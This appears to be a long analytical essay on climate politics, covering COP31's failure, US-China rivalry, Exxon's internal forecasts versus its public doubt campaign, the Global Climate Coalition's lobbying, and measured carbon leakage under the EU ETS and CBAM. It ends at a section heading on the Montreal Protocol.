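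Hobson and colleagues report that the European Union rejected the draft partly because it left out fossil fuels, an omission Saudi Arabia had lobbied for. Panama and several small island states sided with the EU. Considerably more countries would have accepted the text, many of them reluctantly, according to *Why the failure to reach a major deal at UN climate talks*, an AP report carried by Action News Jax.

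Accounts differ on who was to blame for COP 31 ending without a deal. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, writing for a network that campaigns for developing countries, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They say the EU wanted the decision to mention a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, and that the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, opposed the plan. Li Gao, who led China's delegation, said he was disappointed but denied that multilateralism had failed, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*.

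The United States sent no delegation, so COP31 is weak evidence about rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The open dispute was between oil-exporting countries and countries that want to stop burning oil, and rich and poor countries also disagreed over money. If anything, Antalya suggests that climate talks can collapse without a confrontation between the two main rivals. An American delegation might have helped by offering money or hurt by opposing any mention of fossil fuels, and nobody can tell which from the outcome. Earlier agreements remain in force despite the failure, including the 2023 call in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels.

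### Does competition now drive the cuts?

A more hopeful view is that rivalry has started to help the climate, because countries now compete to sell the equipment that replaces fossil fuels. China subsidised its solar and battery factories, which grew huge, and their costs fell. Customers around the world then bought panels because they were cheap, whether or not their governments cared about warming.

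The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels. China also makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Its emissions barely grew in 2025 and are expected to fall this year.

In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This was China's first target for an absolute cut, and it came eight months after Trump ordered the second American exit from the Paris Agreement. Because the cut is measured from the peak, a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. Xi also set a goal of 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2035. China had about 1,400 at the end of 2024, so it needs to add about 200 a year, and it added more than 350 in 2024. Both targets look easy to meet, and China may well exceed them.

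Competition gives a country a reason to build solar factories but not to close coal mines. China began building about 95 gigawatts of coal power in 2024, the most in nearly a decade, and brought about 78 gigawatts into operation in 2025. The new plants may run only part of the time, as a reserve for windless evenings, so emissions need not rise in proportion to capacity. But the plants' owners, workers and provincial governments want them to run. Cutting emissions quickly would mean closing some of them early, a costly step that China has not promised to take.

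Competition also leads governments to keep the cheap equipment out. In 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%, which raises the cost of a $20,000 import to $40,000. He also doubled the tariff on Chinese solar cells to 50%. Although his administration treated climate change as an urgent threat, it made the cheapest means of cutting emissions more expensive for Americans.

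These tariffs are perhaps the closest thing in the climate record to a government refusing a benefit because its rival would gain more. They applied to Chinese cars but not to Korean or German ones, although a car worker in Michigan can lose a job to any of them. Protecting jobs could also explain the difference, because Chinese cars are cheaper and so threaten more jobs. The US government also feared depending on a rival for batteries, which armies need too. That fear has been more credible since 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in electric motors and weapons. Powell's model of relative gains therefore fits batteries better than steel or cement.

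The same rivalry has also produced opposite American policies. Biden responded to China's lead by subsidising American factories. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that cut back support for wind, solar and electric cars, and his government promotes oil and gas instead. American emissions rose in 2025, partly because data centres for artificial intelligence needed more electricity. The administration has threatened tariffs on countries that support a carbon tax on shipping, according to Newsmax. In October 2025, under American pressure, governments postponed their vote on that tax for a year.

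## What company and lobby archives show about manufactured doubt

Rivalry with China is only one explanation for American climate policy. From 1989 onwards, companies that sold or burned fossil fuels paid for a campaign against limits on emissions, and part of it aimed to persuade Americans that the science was too uncertain to act on. Some of the companies' internal papers are now public, so historians can compare what company scientists knew with what the companies told the public. Working out how many votes the campaign changed is much harder.

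### How scientists traced the warming to human emissions

To attribute warming to human emissions, scientists first have to detect a change too large to be natural variation, then show that human emissions explain it better than the sun, volcanoes or slow shifts in the oceans. They run climate models with natural influences alone and again with human emissions added, and compare both results with measured temperatures. They also check which parts of the atmosphere have warmed. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, but instruments have recorded warming in the lower part and cooling in the stratosphere above it, as expected from greenhouse gases.

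Warming from emissions can take decades to detect. Suppose emissions warm the planet by 0.2°C per decade and natural variation can push temperatures up or down by 0.3°C. After ten years nobody can tell the warming from natural variation, but after forty it has reached 0.8°C and is hard to explain any other way. A scientist in 1982 could therefore expect a great deal of warming and honestly report no clear sign of it yet.

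The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has strengthened its conclusion in every major report since 1995.

| Year | The IPCC's conclusion on human influence |
|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (a chance of at least 66%) |
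| 2007 | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause (over 95%) |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

When senators debated Kyoto in 1997, the IPCC had published only the first of these. A critic could fairly say that nobody knew how much of the warming people had caused. William O'Keefe, a senior official of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, went much further in the Washington Post that year. He wrote that, according to the IPCC, scientists had not yet distinguished any human effect from natural variation. Franta (2021) points out in *Weaponizing economics* that the IPCC had found the opposite.

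Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by interested parties to make settled findings look unsettled. Misreporting the IPCC's conclusion counts, but pointing out the questions it left open does not.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the oil company's temperature projections against measured temperatures up to 2019. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

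Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, matched the measurements within the margin of error. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if these count as one, ten of 12 matched, or 83%. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government models from the same era gave 0.19°C. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC first reported it in 1995.

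Exxon's forecasts agreed with what independent scientists were saying at the time, and no company scientist suggested that warming might not happen. A 1982 briefing that included one of the projections circulated widely among managers. These findings are better evidence of what executives believed than the forecasts' accuracy, which nobody at Exxon could have known in 1982.

Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". In the company's 1982 projection, the difference was about 1.3°C.

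Supran and colleagues are not neutral. They disclose in the paper that two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. But the documents are public, so a sceptical reader can redo the comparison.

### What the company told the public

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes (2017), compared the company's words instead of its numbers. They classified 187 documents by whether each accepted or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused. To allow for honest uncertainty, they excused doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the planet was warming, and up to 1995 about the human role.

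Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the scientific papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted human-caused warming. Only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did so, and 81% expressed doubt. The papers went mostly to specialists, while the newspaper pieces reached millions of readers.

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for honest doubt, because nearly all of them date from before 1990. Without that allowance, 61% of them mix acceptance and doubt, and only 17% express only acceptance. The contrast between the papers and the advertisements is more convincing, since they contradict each other even when they date from the same years.

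Exxon and Mobil were also separate companies until 1999. Exxon did most of the internal research, while Mobil bought the advertisements of the 1990s, so part of the contrast between the research and the advertisements is a contrast between two companies. This does not clear either company. In 1995 Mobil helped write an industry lobby's internal primer, which dismissed climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. A year later Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, publicly called the link between fossil fuels and climate an "unproved theory". The advertisements kept raising doubts after the merger.

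The evidence supports the charge that the company misled the public about findings it had helped to produce. Supran and Oreskes rejected the popular charge that it hid its research. Its scientists published dozens of papers, and one of them contributed to the IPCC's reports.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Oil companies were a minority in the first big American lobby against limits on carbon. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, and it had 79 members at its peak two years later. Brulle reconstructed its history in *Advocating inaction* (2022) from tax filings, testimony to Congress, archives, interviews and 842 press mentions. On average, electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45% of the members and oil and gas 15%, though the American Petroleum Institute represented all the major oil companies. The founders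 had just seen the Montreal Protocol impose binding cuts on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they wanted to avoid the same for carbon.

By September 1990 the coalition was making the three arguments it would rely on for a decade: the science was uncertain, limits would damage the economy, and developing countries had to be included. At the 1992 Rio conference it insisted that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle thinks the coalition chose this demand because developing countries would never accept it, which would rule out binding cuts for anyone. If so, the coalition objected to exempting competitors in order to block a treaty rather than to get a fairer one.

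In December 1995, the month the IPCC reported a human influence on climate, the coalition's own scientists undercut its first argument by rejecting the contrarians' case in the primer that Mobil had helped write. The coalition still joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter on attribution, whom critics accused of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended Santer, governments endorsed the report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October.

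After this failure the coalition relied more on cost. Brulle found that its main arguments against the Kyoto Protocol were economic.

### Paying for estimates of the cost

The cost figures came largely from consultants that industry had hired. In 1991 the API commissioned a study from Charles River Associates. Its author, David Montgomery, concluded that cutting American emissions by 20% would require a tax of $200 per ton of carbon, or about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide, and shrink the economy by 1.7% by 2020. The API hired him again to analyse Bill Clinton's proposed energy tax, an international treaty and finally the Kyoto Protocol. Franta traces how the results reached Congress, often without any mention of who had paid for them.

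The design of the models made high cost estimates almost inevitable. In the 1997 version, the economy reduced emissions mainly by using less energy. It could also switch to clean energy, but only at six times the price of fossil fuel, and the price of clean energy never fell. More important, the study put no value on the benefits of avoiding climate change. Paul Bernstein, who co-wrote it, later told Franta that he stood by the cost estimates but regretted that he could not tell the whole story. He thought leaving out the benefits had "served the API's purpose".

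Both industry's and the Clinton administration's estimates of what Kyoto would cost were open to question. In 1998 Montgomery and Bernstein put the cost at $100 billion a year, ten times the administration's estimate, but Clinton's former economists later conceded that they had underestimated it. The cost argument was therefore exaggerated, but it had some basis.

### The two arguments meet in 1997

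In September 1997 the coalition and other trade groups launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty that governments were about to negotiate at Kyoto. Its slogan, "It's not global and it won't work", referred to the exemption of countries such as China and India and contained no claim about climate science. According to Brulle, the campaign centred on higher petrol prices and harm to the economy.

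The same industries questioned the science elsewhere. In one of its newspaper pieces that year, Mobil argued that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil". In another, it cited Charles River Associates on the costs and said climatologists were unsure whether man-made gases were linked to global warming. Anyone who read these pieces and saw the campaign would have heard that the problem the treaty addressed might not exist and that foreign competitors would not have to help solve it.

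In July 1997, when Chuck Hagel spoke in the Senate for the resolution he had written with Robert Byrd, he quoted cost estimates from Charles River Associates without mentioning that the oil industry had paid for them. He also put two Wall Street Journal articles from that morning into the record. In one, the physicist Fred Singer denied that scientists had reached a consensus. In the other, Jack Kemp, the former congressman, cited Charles River Associates to argue that a treaty would ruin the economy.

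The industry's economic analysis fitted poorly with the public claim that countries exempt from a climate treaty would prosper at America's expense. In a 1996 study, Montgomery and his colleagues predicted that an ambitious treaty could cost rich countries 3.5% of their output. Developing countries could lose about half as much, because rich countries would buy fewer of their exports. By this account, China would have gained on the United States, which would worry a government concerned about relative gains, but China would also have become poorer.

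### Why doubt helps an argument about competitors

Doubt about the science lowers a treaty's expected benefit but not its cost. Montgomery drew a similar contrast in 1992, telling USA Today readers that climate policy would have high costs and "uncertain, distant, and potentially small" benefits.

Doubt has more influence on a government that fears a rival. Suppose a treaty costs the United States 4 and exempts China. The treaty saves each country 10 if human emissions are causing dangerous warming, and nothing if they are not. If the probability that they are is *p*, the United States expects to gain 10*p* − 4 and China expects to gain 10*p*. A government that considers only its own gain will sign if *p* is above 40%.

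China gains 4 more than the United States whatever *p* is, because doubt lowers both countries' benefits equally. In Grieco's formula with *k* = 1, which gives the gap as much weight as the country's own gain, the treaty is worth 10*p* − 8 to the United States, so the government now has to be more than 80% sure of the science before it signs. A lobbyist who lowers a senator's confidence from 90% to 60% will therefore change the senator's vote if the senator worries about China's position, but not if the senator ignores it.

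Uncertainty can also be a reason to act, because warming may turn out much worse than expected. People often buy insurance against dangers that are far from certain. One oil company responded to this argument in a 1998 publication that Supran and Oreskes quote. The writer compared Kyoto to an insurance policy and concluded that it was not "a good time to buy", because the premium was high and the risk unclear.

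### How much did the doubt change?

Internal papers are good evidence of what companies knew and intended, because their writers had little reason to mislead each other. But the surviving papers are far from a random sample. Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019) draws on papers that campaigners, journalists and lawyers obtained while looking mostly for wrongdoing.

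The papers are poor evidence of how much the campaign achieved. E. Bruce Harrison, the coalition's public relations adviser, celebrated the campaign's success in his own account, but he sold such campaigns for a living. White House staff wrote in talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you", but they may have been flattering an ally. Brulle told Grist, an environmental news site, that the coalition had "achieved enormous success", though his paper is more cautious and lists many other influences on American policy.

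The 1997 vote is the clearest case in which doubt probably did not decide the result, since the $13 million campaign began two months later. Byrd and John Kerry both accepted that climate change was a real danger and voted for the resolution anyway, so it would very likely have passed even if every senator had shared that view. When the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, its members saw no need, because the resolution and a Republican Senate already stood in the treaty's way.

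Doubt could have mattered more in a ratification vote, because senators who thought warming was unproven had no reason to support even a treaty that bound China. No such treaty reached the Senate, so nobody knows how many would have rejected it for that reason.

Objections about competitors also persisted among politicians who did not dispute the science. Bush accepted in June 2001 that people were largely responsible for the rise in greenhouse gases, and still rejected Kyoto. When Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol, its environment minister, Peter Kent, complained that it did not cover the United States or China, but he did not dispute the science. In the Senate, however, the scientific dispute never really ended. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said in 2003 that the human role was "far from settled", and he quoted Charles River Associates against one climate bill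 after another for the next decade.

Industry opposition has sometimes failed outside the United States. Business groups in Canada and Japan fought ratification of the Kyoto Protocol and lost, and the European Union put a price on industrial carbon emissions in 2005 even though many of the companies affected objected. But these cases are weak evidence about the effect of doubt, because European companies mostly argued about cost and rarely attacked the science. Europe's stronger policies are therefore equally consistent with doubt having done real damage in the United States and with Europe's Kyoto target having been cheaper to meet.

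Experiments show that doubt can change what people believe. In a 2017 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans different messages about climate science. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When participants also saw a petition in which thousands of supposed experts denied human-caused warming, the gain almost disappeared. The researchers measured beliefs straight after a single exposure and did not test how long the effect lasts or whether it changes votes.

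The best estimate of lobbying's effect on legislation is for the cap-and-trade bill that the House of Representatives narrowly passed in 2009, by 219 votes to 212, and the Senate never voted on. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with what each spent on lobbying. They estimated in 2019 that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%. But the estimate covers all lobbying, and the industry numbers that Franta found politicians quoting against the bill were about jobs, so doubt about the science accounts for an unknown part of the 13 points.

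## How much carbon leakage has been measured

When senators warned in 1997 that a one-sided treaty would send factories abroad, they relied on forecasts that nobody could check, because no large economy had put a price on industrial carbon. The EU ETS has priced European industry's carbon emissions since 2005, and economists looking for the predicted losses have mostly found small ones. But European industry received most of its permits free over those two decades, so the senators' fear has not yet been fully tested.

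### How a cut in one country raises emissions in another

The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad as a share of the cut at home. At a rate of 10%, a European cut of 100 million tonnes lowers world emissions by 90 million tonnes. At 100%, world emissions stay the same, and above 100% they rise.

Leakage can happen in several ways. A steelmaker that pays for its carbon emissions may lose sales to a foreign mill that doesn't. It may also keep its old plant running but build the next one abroad, which takes longer and is harder to reverse. Less obviously, if Europe burns less coal and gas, world fuel prices drop a little and power stations elsewhere burn more. This can happen without any European firm losing an order, so it harms the climate but has little to do with competitiveness.

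A carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, which economists call negative leakage. This can happen, for example, if the price leads engineers to develop cleaner equipment that foreign firms then buy.

### What the models forecast

Before a policy starts, economists have to estimate leakage with a model. Many use general equilibrium models, which represent the main industries and regions of the world economy and let prices adjust until supply matches demand. They run the model with and without the carbon price and compare emissions abroad. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how many builders would switch from German to Turkish steel if German steel cost 5% more.

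*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies from around the world, of which 41 were forecasts and 23 measured what happened after a system started. The review excluded another 15 measurement studies because of a medium or high risk of bias.

Twenty-five of the forecasting studies gave leakage rates that the reviewers could compare. The rates averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Even at the highest rate, a country's own cut would still reduce global emissions, though the climate benefit might be worth much less than the cut cost.

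The forecasts depend heavily on which countries take part. The predicted leakage rate falls by almost 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a policy covers. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins Europe's effort, because China has a large market and a lot of heavy industry. If that model is right, most of Europe's competitiveness problem depends on whether China joins.

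Policies designed to prevent leakage, such as a charge on imports, lower forecast leakage rates by about 9 percentage points. General equilibrium models give rates about 17 points lower than narrower models, although earlier reviews found the opposite.

Higher carbon prices were not associated with more leakage in the forecasts. Most of the models calculate the price using some of the same assumptions that determine leakage, so a simple comparison can't isolate the price's effect on leakage or show that firms ignore the price.

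### What economists found afterwards

To measure leakage after a policy starts, researchers must estimate what would have happened without the policy. They usually compare firms or industries that face a carbon price with similar ones that don't. Chen and colleagues pooled the results for four kinds of leakage.

| What researchers looked for | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
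|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in international trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity from outside the regulated American states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moving within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment moving elsewhere | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Each row measures a different effect, and none of them is a leakage rate, so a bigger number in one row doesn't mean more leakage than in another. If an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect. Only the interval for investment clearly excludes zero.

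Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan compared European manufacturing industries with high and low permit costs, using data for 2004, 2007 and 2011 on the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them. They found no evidence that the EU ETS had increased Europe's imports of carbon-intensive goods or reduced its exports of them. One likely reason is that, for nearly all of European manufacturing, permits cost less than 1% of what firms spent on materials.

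Multinational companies should find it easiest to move production, because they already have plants in several countries. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues examined 1,122 of them, 261 of which had plants in the EU ETS, using their reported emissions by region from 2007 to 2014. The regulated companies did not shift emissions out of Europe, even to countries with weak climate policies. However, this comparison would not detect emissions that moved because a European company lost customers to a separate Chinese one.

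Studies of German and Italian firms, by contrast, found that the EU ETS increased investment abroad, especially in industries that trade a lot or can move easily. But some investment studies count foreign subsidiaries rather than tonnes of carbon dioxide. A German firm that opens a factory in Turkey to serve Turkish customers adds to that count even if it closes nothing in Germany. Another study that Chen and colleagues reviewed found investment leakage in Europe's most polluting industries, but only a small effect overall.

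Some of the clearest leakage has occurred within countries, where moving production is easier because it doesn't involve a tariff or a foreign legal system. When several Chinese cities and provinces started trial carbon markets, firms there invested more in other regions within about three years and shifted emissions to sister companies outside the scheme, although permits cost only about $5 per tonne. When a group of states in the north-eastern United States capped emissions from power stations, utilities bought more electricity from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states. But in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies also cut emissions at sites that the local schemes did not regulate.

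### The studies that found more

Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) found evidence of much higher leakage in *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, a working paper for the European Central Bank. They compared emissions from 2000 to 2016 in the industries that the EU ETS regulates with emissions in the same industries outside Europe. After 2005, regulated industries in Europe cut their emissions by about 6 percentage points more than the same industries abroad. But emissions from those industries rose abroad by more than they fell in Europe. If the EU ETS caused the whole increase, leakage exceeded 100%.

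China's steel output more than doubled between 2005 and 2016, mainly to supply its own building boom, and those mills would very probably have opened whatever Europe charged for carbon. Böning and colleagues tried to allow for industries and countries that were already following different trends, but their data cover only five years before the EU ETS began, which is a short period for establishing a trend. Their paper is better evidence that European and foreign industry diverged than that the carbon price caused the divergence.

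Another of its findings is harder to dismiss. In regulated industries, output tended to be lower where companies relied more on carbon-intensive materials from inside the EU, and higher where they bought such materials outside it. For foreign-owned companies, this pattern grew stronger when permits cost more. One would expect this if European suppliers were passing on the cost of their permits.

In a 2024 study, Maria Wang and Tero Kuusi also found a small amount of leakage from the EU ETS, using newer OECD data on the carbon emitted in making Europe's imports. Chen and colleagues say the study shows that leakage can appear when the rules are strict and researchers account for how carbon-intensive foreign producers are. The value of imports in euros can stay the same while the emissions from making them rise.

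These comparisons cannot detect leakage through cheaper fuel, because a lower world coal price affects regulated and unregulated firms alike. The measurements therefore support the claim that European industry lost few sales to foreign competitors at the carbon prices it faced, but they do not show that total leakage was small.

### Did free permits prevent the damage?

An ETS permit allows its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments can auction permits or give them away. *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing by López Hernández for the European Parliament, describes how free permits are allocated to industry. Regulators set a benchmark equal to the average emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10% of plants. Industries at high risk of leakage receive free permits up to the benchmark and have to buy the rest.

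Suppose a steel mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and receives free permits up to a benchmark of 1.8 tonnes. With permits at €75, the mill pays €15 per tonne of steel to cover the remaining 0.2 tonnes. Without free permits it would pay €150, roughly a quarter of the price of ordinary steel.

Free permits have covered more than 90% of the EU's industrial emissions, according to *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Until 2012, heavy industry got more free permits than it needed. Permits also cost less than €10 for most of the years from 2012 to 2017. Most leakage studies cover this period, so their results could mean either that industry was never likely to leave or that it stayed because it paid so little.

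Some evidence supports the first explanation. A free permit is still worth money, because a mill that makes one tonne less steel can sell the permits it saves. Unless its allocation falls with its output, the mill has the same reason to raise its prices as one that bought its permits. Many firms did raise their prices. Bruegel lists these increases as one source of the windfall profits that the consultancy CE Delft estimated at €26 billion to €46 billion for 15 industries between 2008 and 2019. The other sources were surplus permits and cheap foreign credits. Firms that could charge customers for permits they had received free probably faced little risk of losing those customers to foreign rivals, at least while permits were cheap.

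For a 2014 paper, Ralf Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries. They asked whether carbon pricing would make the firm move production abroad or close, and how the answer would change if the firm received free permits for most of its emissions. On a scale from 1 (no effect) to 5 (closure), the average firm scored below 2. They concluded that the EU was overcompensating industry by a wide margin. By redirecting the same number of free permits to the firms most likely to leave, governments could have reduced the risk of job losses by more than half.

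But the interviews also support the second explanation, because some managers said free permits would make them less likely to leave. A firm that closed its European plant generally lost its permits, so it had a reason to stay even if it was losing sales. The EU almost certainly gave away more permits than it needed to, but that doesn't mean it could have given away none, particularly at today's price of nearly €80.

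### What the end of free permits could reveal

Researchers would ideally separate the two explanations by comparing similar plants that face the same foreign competitors and carbon price but receive different shares of free permits. If plants with fewer free permits lose more sales, free permits were preventing leakage; if not, the fear of leakage was exaggerated.

Current EU law is about to create such differences. Since January 2026, the EU has been withdrawing free permits from iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen. The table applies López Hernández's figures for the withdrawal to a mill that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, with permits at €75. For simplicity, it assumes that the mill started with free permits for all its emissions and that the benchmark doesn't change.

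| Year | Share of free permits remaining | Carbon cost per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €4 |
| 2028 | 90% | €15 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €73 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | €110 |
| 2034 | 0% | €150 |

The added cost in 2026 is too small for researchers to detect much, so the useful evidence should start arriving around 2030.

Even then, it will be hard to interpret, because the EU is introducing the CBAM while withdrawing free permits. If European mills keep their customers at home, that could mean foreign competition was never a serious threat or that the border charge stopped it. Exports offer a better test, because a European mill selling steel in Egypt will lose its free permits, but the border charge won't raise its competitors' costs there. If European mills lose sales abroad but not at home, and steel exporters from other countries keep their sales, carbon costs would be the likely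 cause.

Leakage could also be tested among manufacturers that use steel. A European maker of washing machines will pay more for steel, while the charge has so far not applied to imported washing machines. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the CBAM to 180 such products from 2028, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*, a trade press report. It also proposed a temporary fund to repay exporters part of their carbon costs. Both measures might prevent leakage, but they would make it harder to learn how much would have occurred without them. On 1 December 2026, governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the CBAM, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

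### The border charge and its critics

The CBAM covers the five products losing free permits, plus electricity. Importers owe the charge on goods that have arrived since 1 January 2026, but they only start paying in February 2027. They will have to buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, at a price that follows the EU ETS price. Making a tonne of Indian steel releases 2.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €75 per certificate, Singh and Agarwal calculate in *How the European Union's carbon tax works*, the potential charge is about €190 per tonne of steel. The actual charge will be lower at first because it takes account of the free permits that European mills still receive.

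Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home from the EU's border charge, the CBAM. If China charged its steelmakers as much for carbon as Europe does, Chinese steel would enter the EU free of the charge, and Beijing would keep the revenue. The CBAM therefore gives a rival a reason to adopt the same restraint, much as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, probably in part because of the CBAM, though Chinese permits cost far less than European ones.

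Even so, China joined the other BRICS countries in August 2026 in calling the CBAM "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist", according to Business Standard's *Brics nations oppose EU's CBAM, say it burdens developing economies*. They object that poorer countries will have to pay although they did much less to cause global warming. Singh and Agarwal add that India has produced about 3.6% of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1751, compared with almost a fifth for the EU's members. The European Commission wants 75% of the revenue, about €1.4 billion a year, for the EU budget. Sending that money to the exporting countries would answer much of the objection.

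Critics also doubt that the charge will help the climate. The Indian research institute ICRIER forecasts that it could reduce India's steel exports to the EU by 24% but global steel industry emissions by only about 1%, because European mills would make more steel. India's iron and steel exports to the EU fell by 13% in the first four months of 2026, but this doesn't confirm the forecast, because exports change for many reasons and importers had not yet paid the charge.

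Russia has challenged the CBAM at the World Trade Organization, which set up a panel on 25 September 2026 to hear the case, according to Garg's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*. Russia also argues that the EU's free permits are an illegal export subsidy. Financial Express' *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporters' interests* reported that the United States, China and India have reserved the right to give their views. Jodey Arrington, the chairman of the US House budget committee, has complained that the charge discriminates against American producers. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, thus both have objections to the main policy meant to keep countries that limit their emissions from being put at a competitive disadvantage.

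### The 2026 review of the EU ETS

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed to phase out free permits for products under the CBAM more slowly, finishing in 2038 instead of 2034. Other industries would also keep free permits after 2030. The cap on emissions would tighten more slowly, at an annual rate of 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, compared with 4.3% now. The Commission defends the slower tightening in its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) by pointing out that the current rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, sooner than EU law requires.

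Companies would have to earn their free permits by investing an equal amount in cutting emissions within the EU. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) reports that they would receive 80% of the permits in advance and the rest after investing. A company that moved its operations out of the EU would have to return permits, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets. This targets relocation much more directly than unconditional free permits do. However, environmental groups call the conditions weak in EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026), and object that lowering the emissions cap more slowly would allow hundreds of millions of tonnes of extra emissions.

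Reuters reported that the changes were partly a response to Italy, Poland and industries that said the EU ETS made them less competitive. Spain warned that weakening the system would punish companies that had already invested in cutting emissions. Governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on the final law. If they accept the new date, researchers will have to wait until 2038 to see how European steelmakers do without any free permits.

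### Why small effects can decide politics

Studies of the EU ETS have generally found modest effects on profits and jobs and limited effects on national income, although Bruegel notes more strain in the carbon-intensive economies of central and eastern Europe. Local losses can be severe even when the average effect is small. If a carbon price eliminated 30,000 steel jobs in a country with 30 million workers, the country would lose 0.1% of its jobs and might create as many elsewhere within weeks. But if 20,000 of those jobs were in a region with 100,000 workers, a fifth of the region's workers would lose their jobs.

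The people in that region know exactly what they have lost and which policy to blame. The benefits of a slightly cooler climate are spread over billions of people, most of whom live in other countries or haven't been born. Political systems that represent places give regional losses extra weight. West Virginia has as many senators as California, and Poland can resist a European law on behalf of its coal regions.

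Governments also have to decide how to respond to a company's threat to leave before they know whether it is real. If they ignore a real threat, everyone sees the plant close, whereas the cost of giving in to a bluff is hard to notice because it is spread across all taxpayers. In November 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million additional free permits for energy-intensive industries between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. At €75 each, the permits would be worth about €9 billion.

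Losses like these can matter a great deal to a legislature while barely affecting the balance between rival states. In the earlier example of 10% leakage, 10 million tonnes of emissions moved abroad. If all of it came from steel production moving to China, and each tonne of steel emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, China would add 5 million tonnes of steel a year to the about one billion it already makes.

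## Why the ozone treaty succeeded where climate treaties stalled

The ozone layer, a band of gas 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and use of the main CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. A UN scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

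The United States pushed hardest for the Montreal Protocol, seeking cuts of 95% when the European Community wanted only a freeze. They later switched sides on Kyoto, which the Community championed and the United States rejected. A general national attitude to the environment can't explain that reversal.

### What each treaty was worth to the United States

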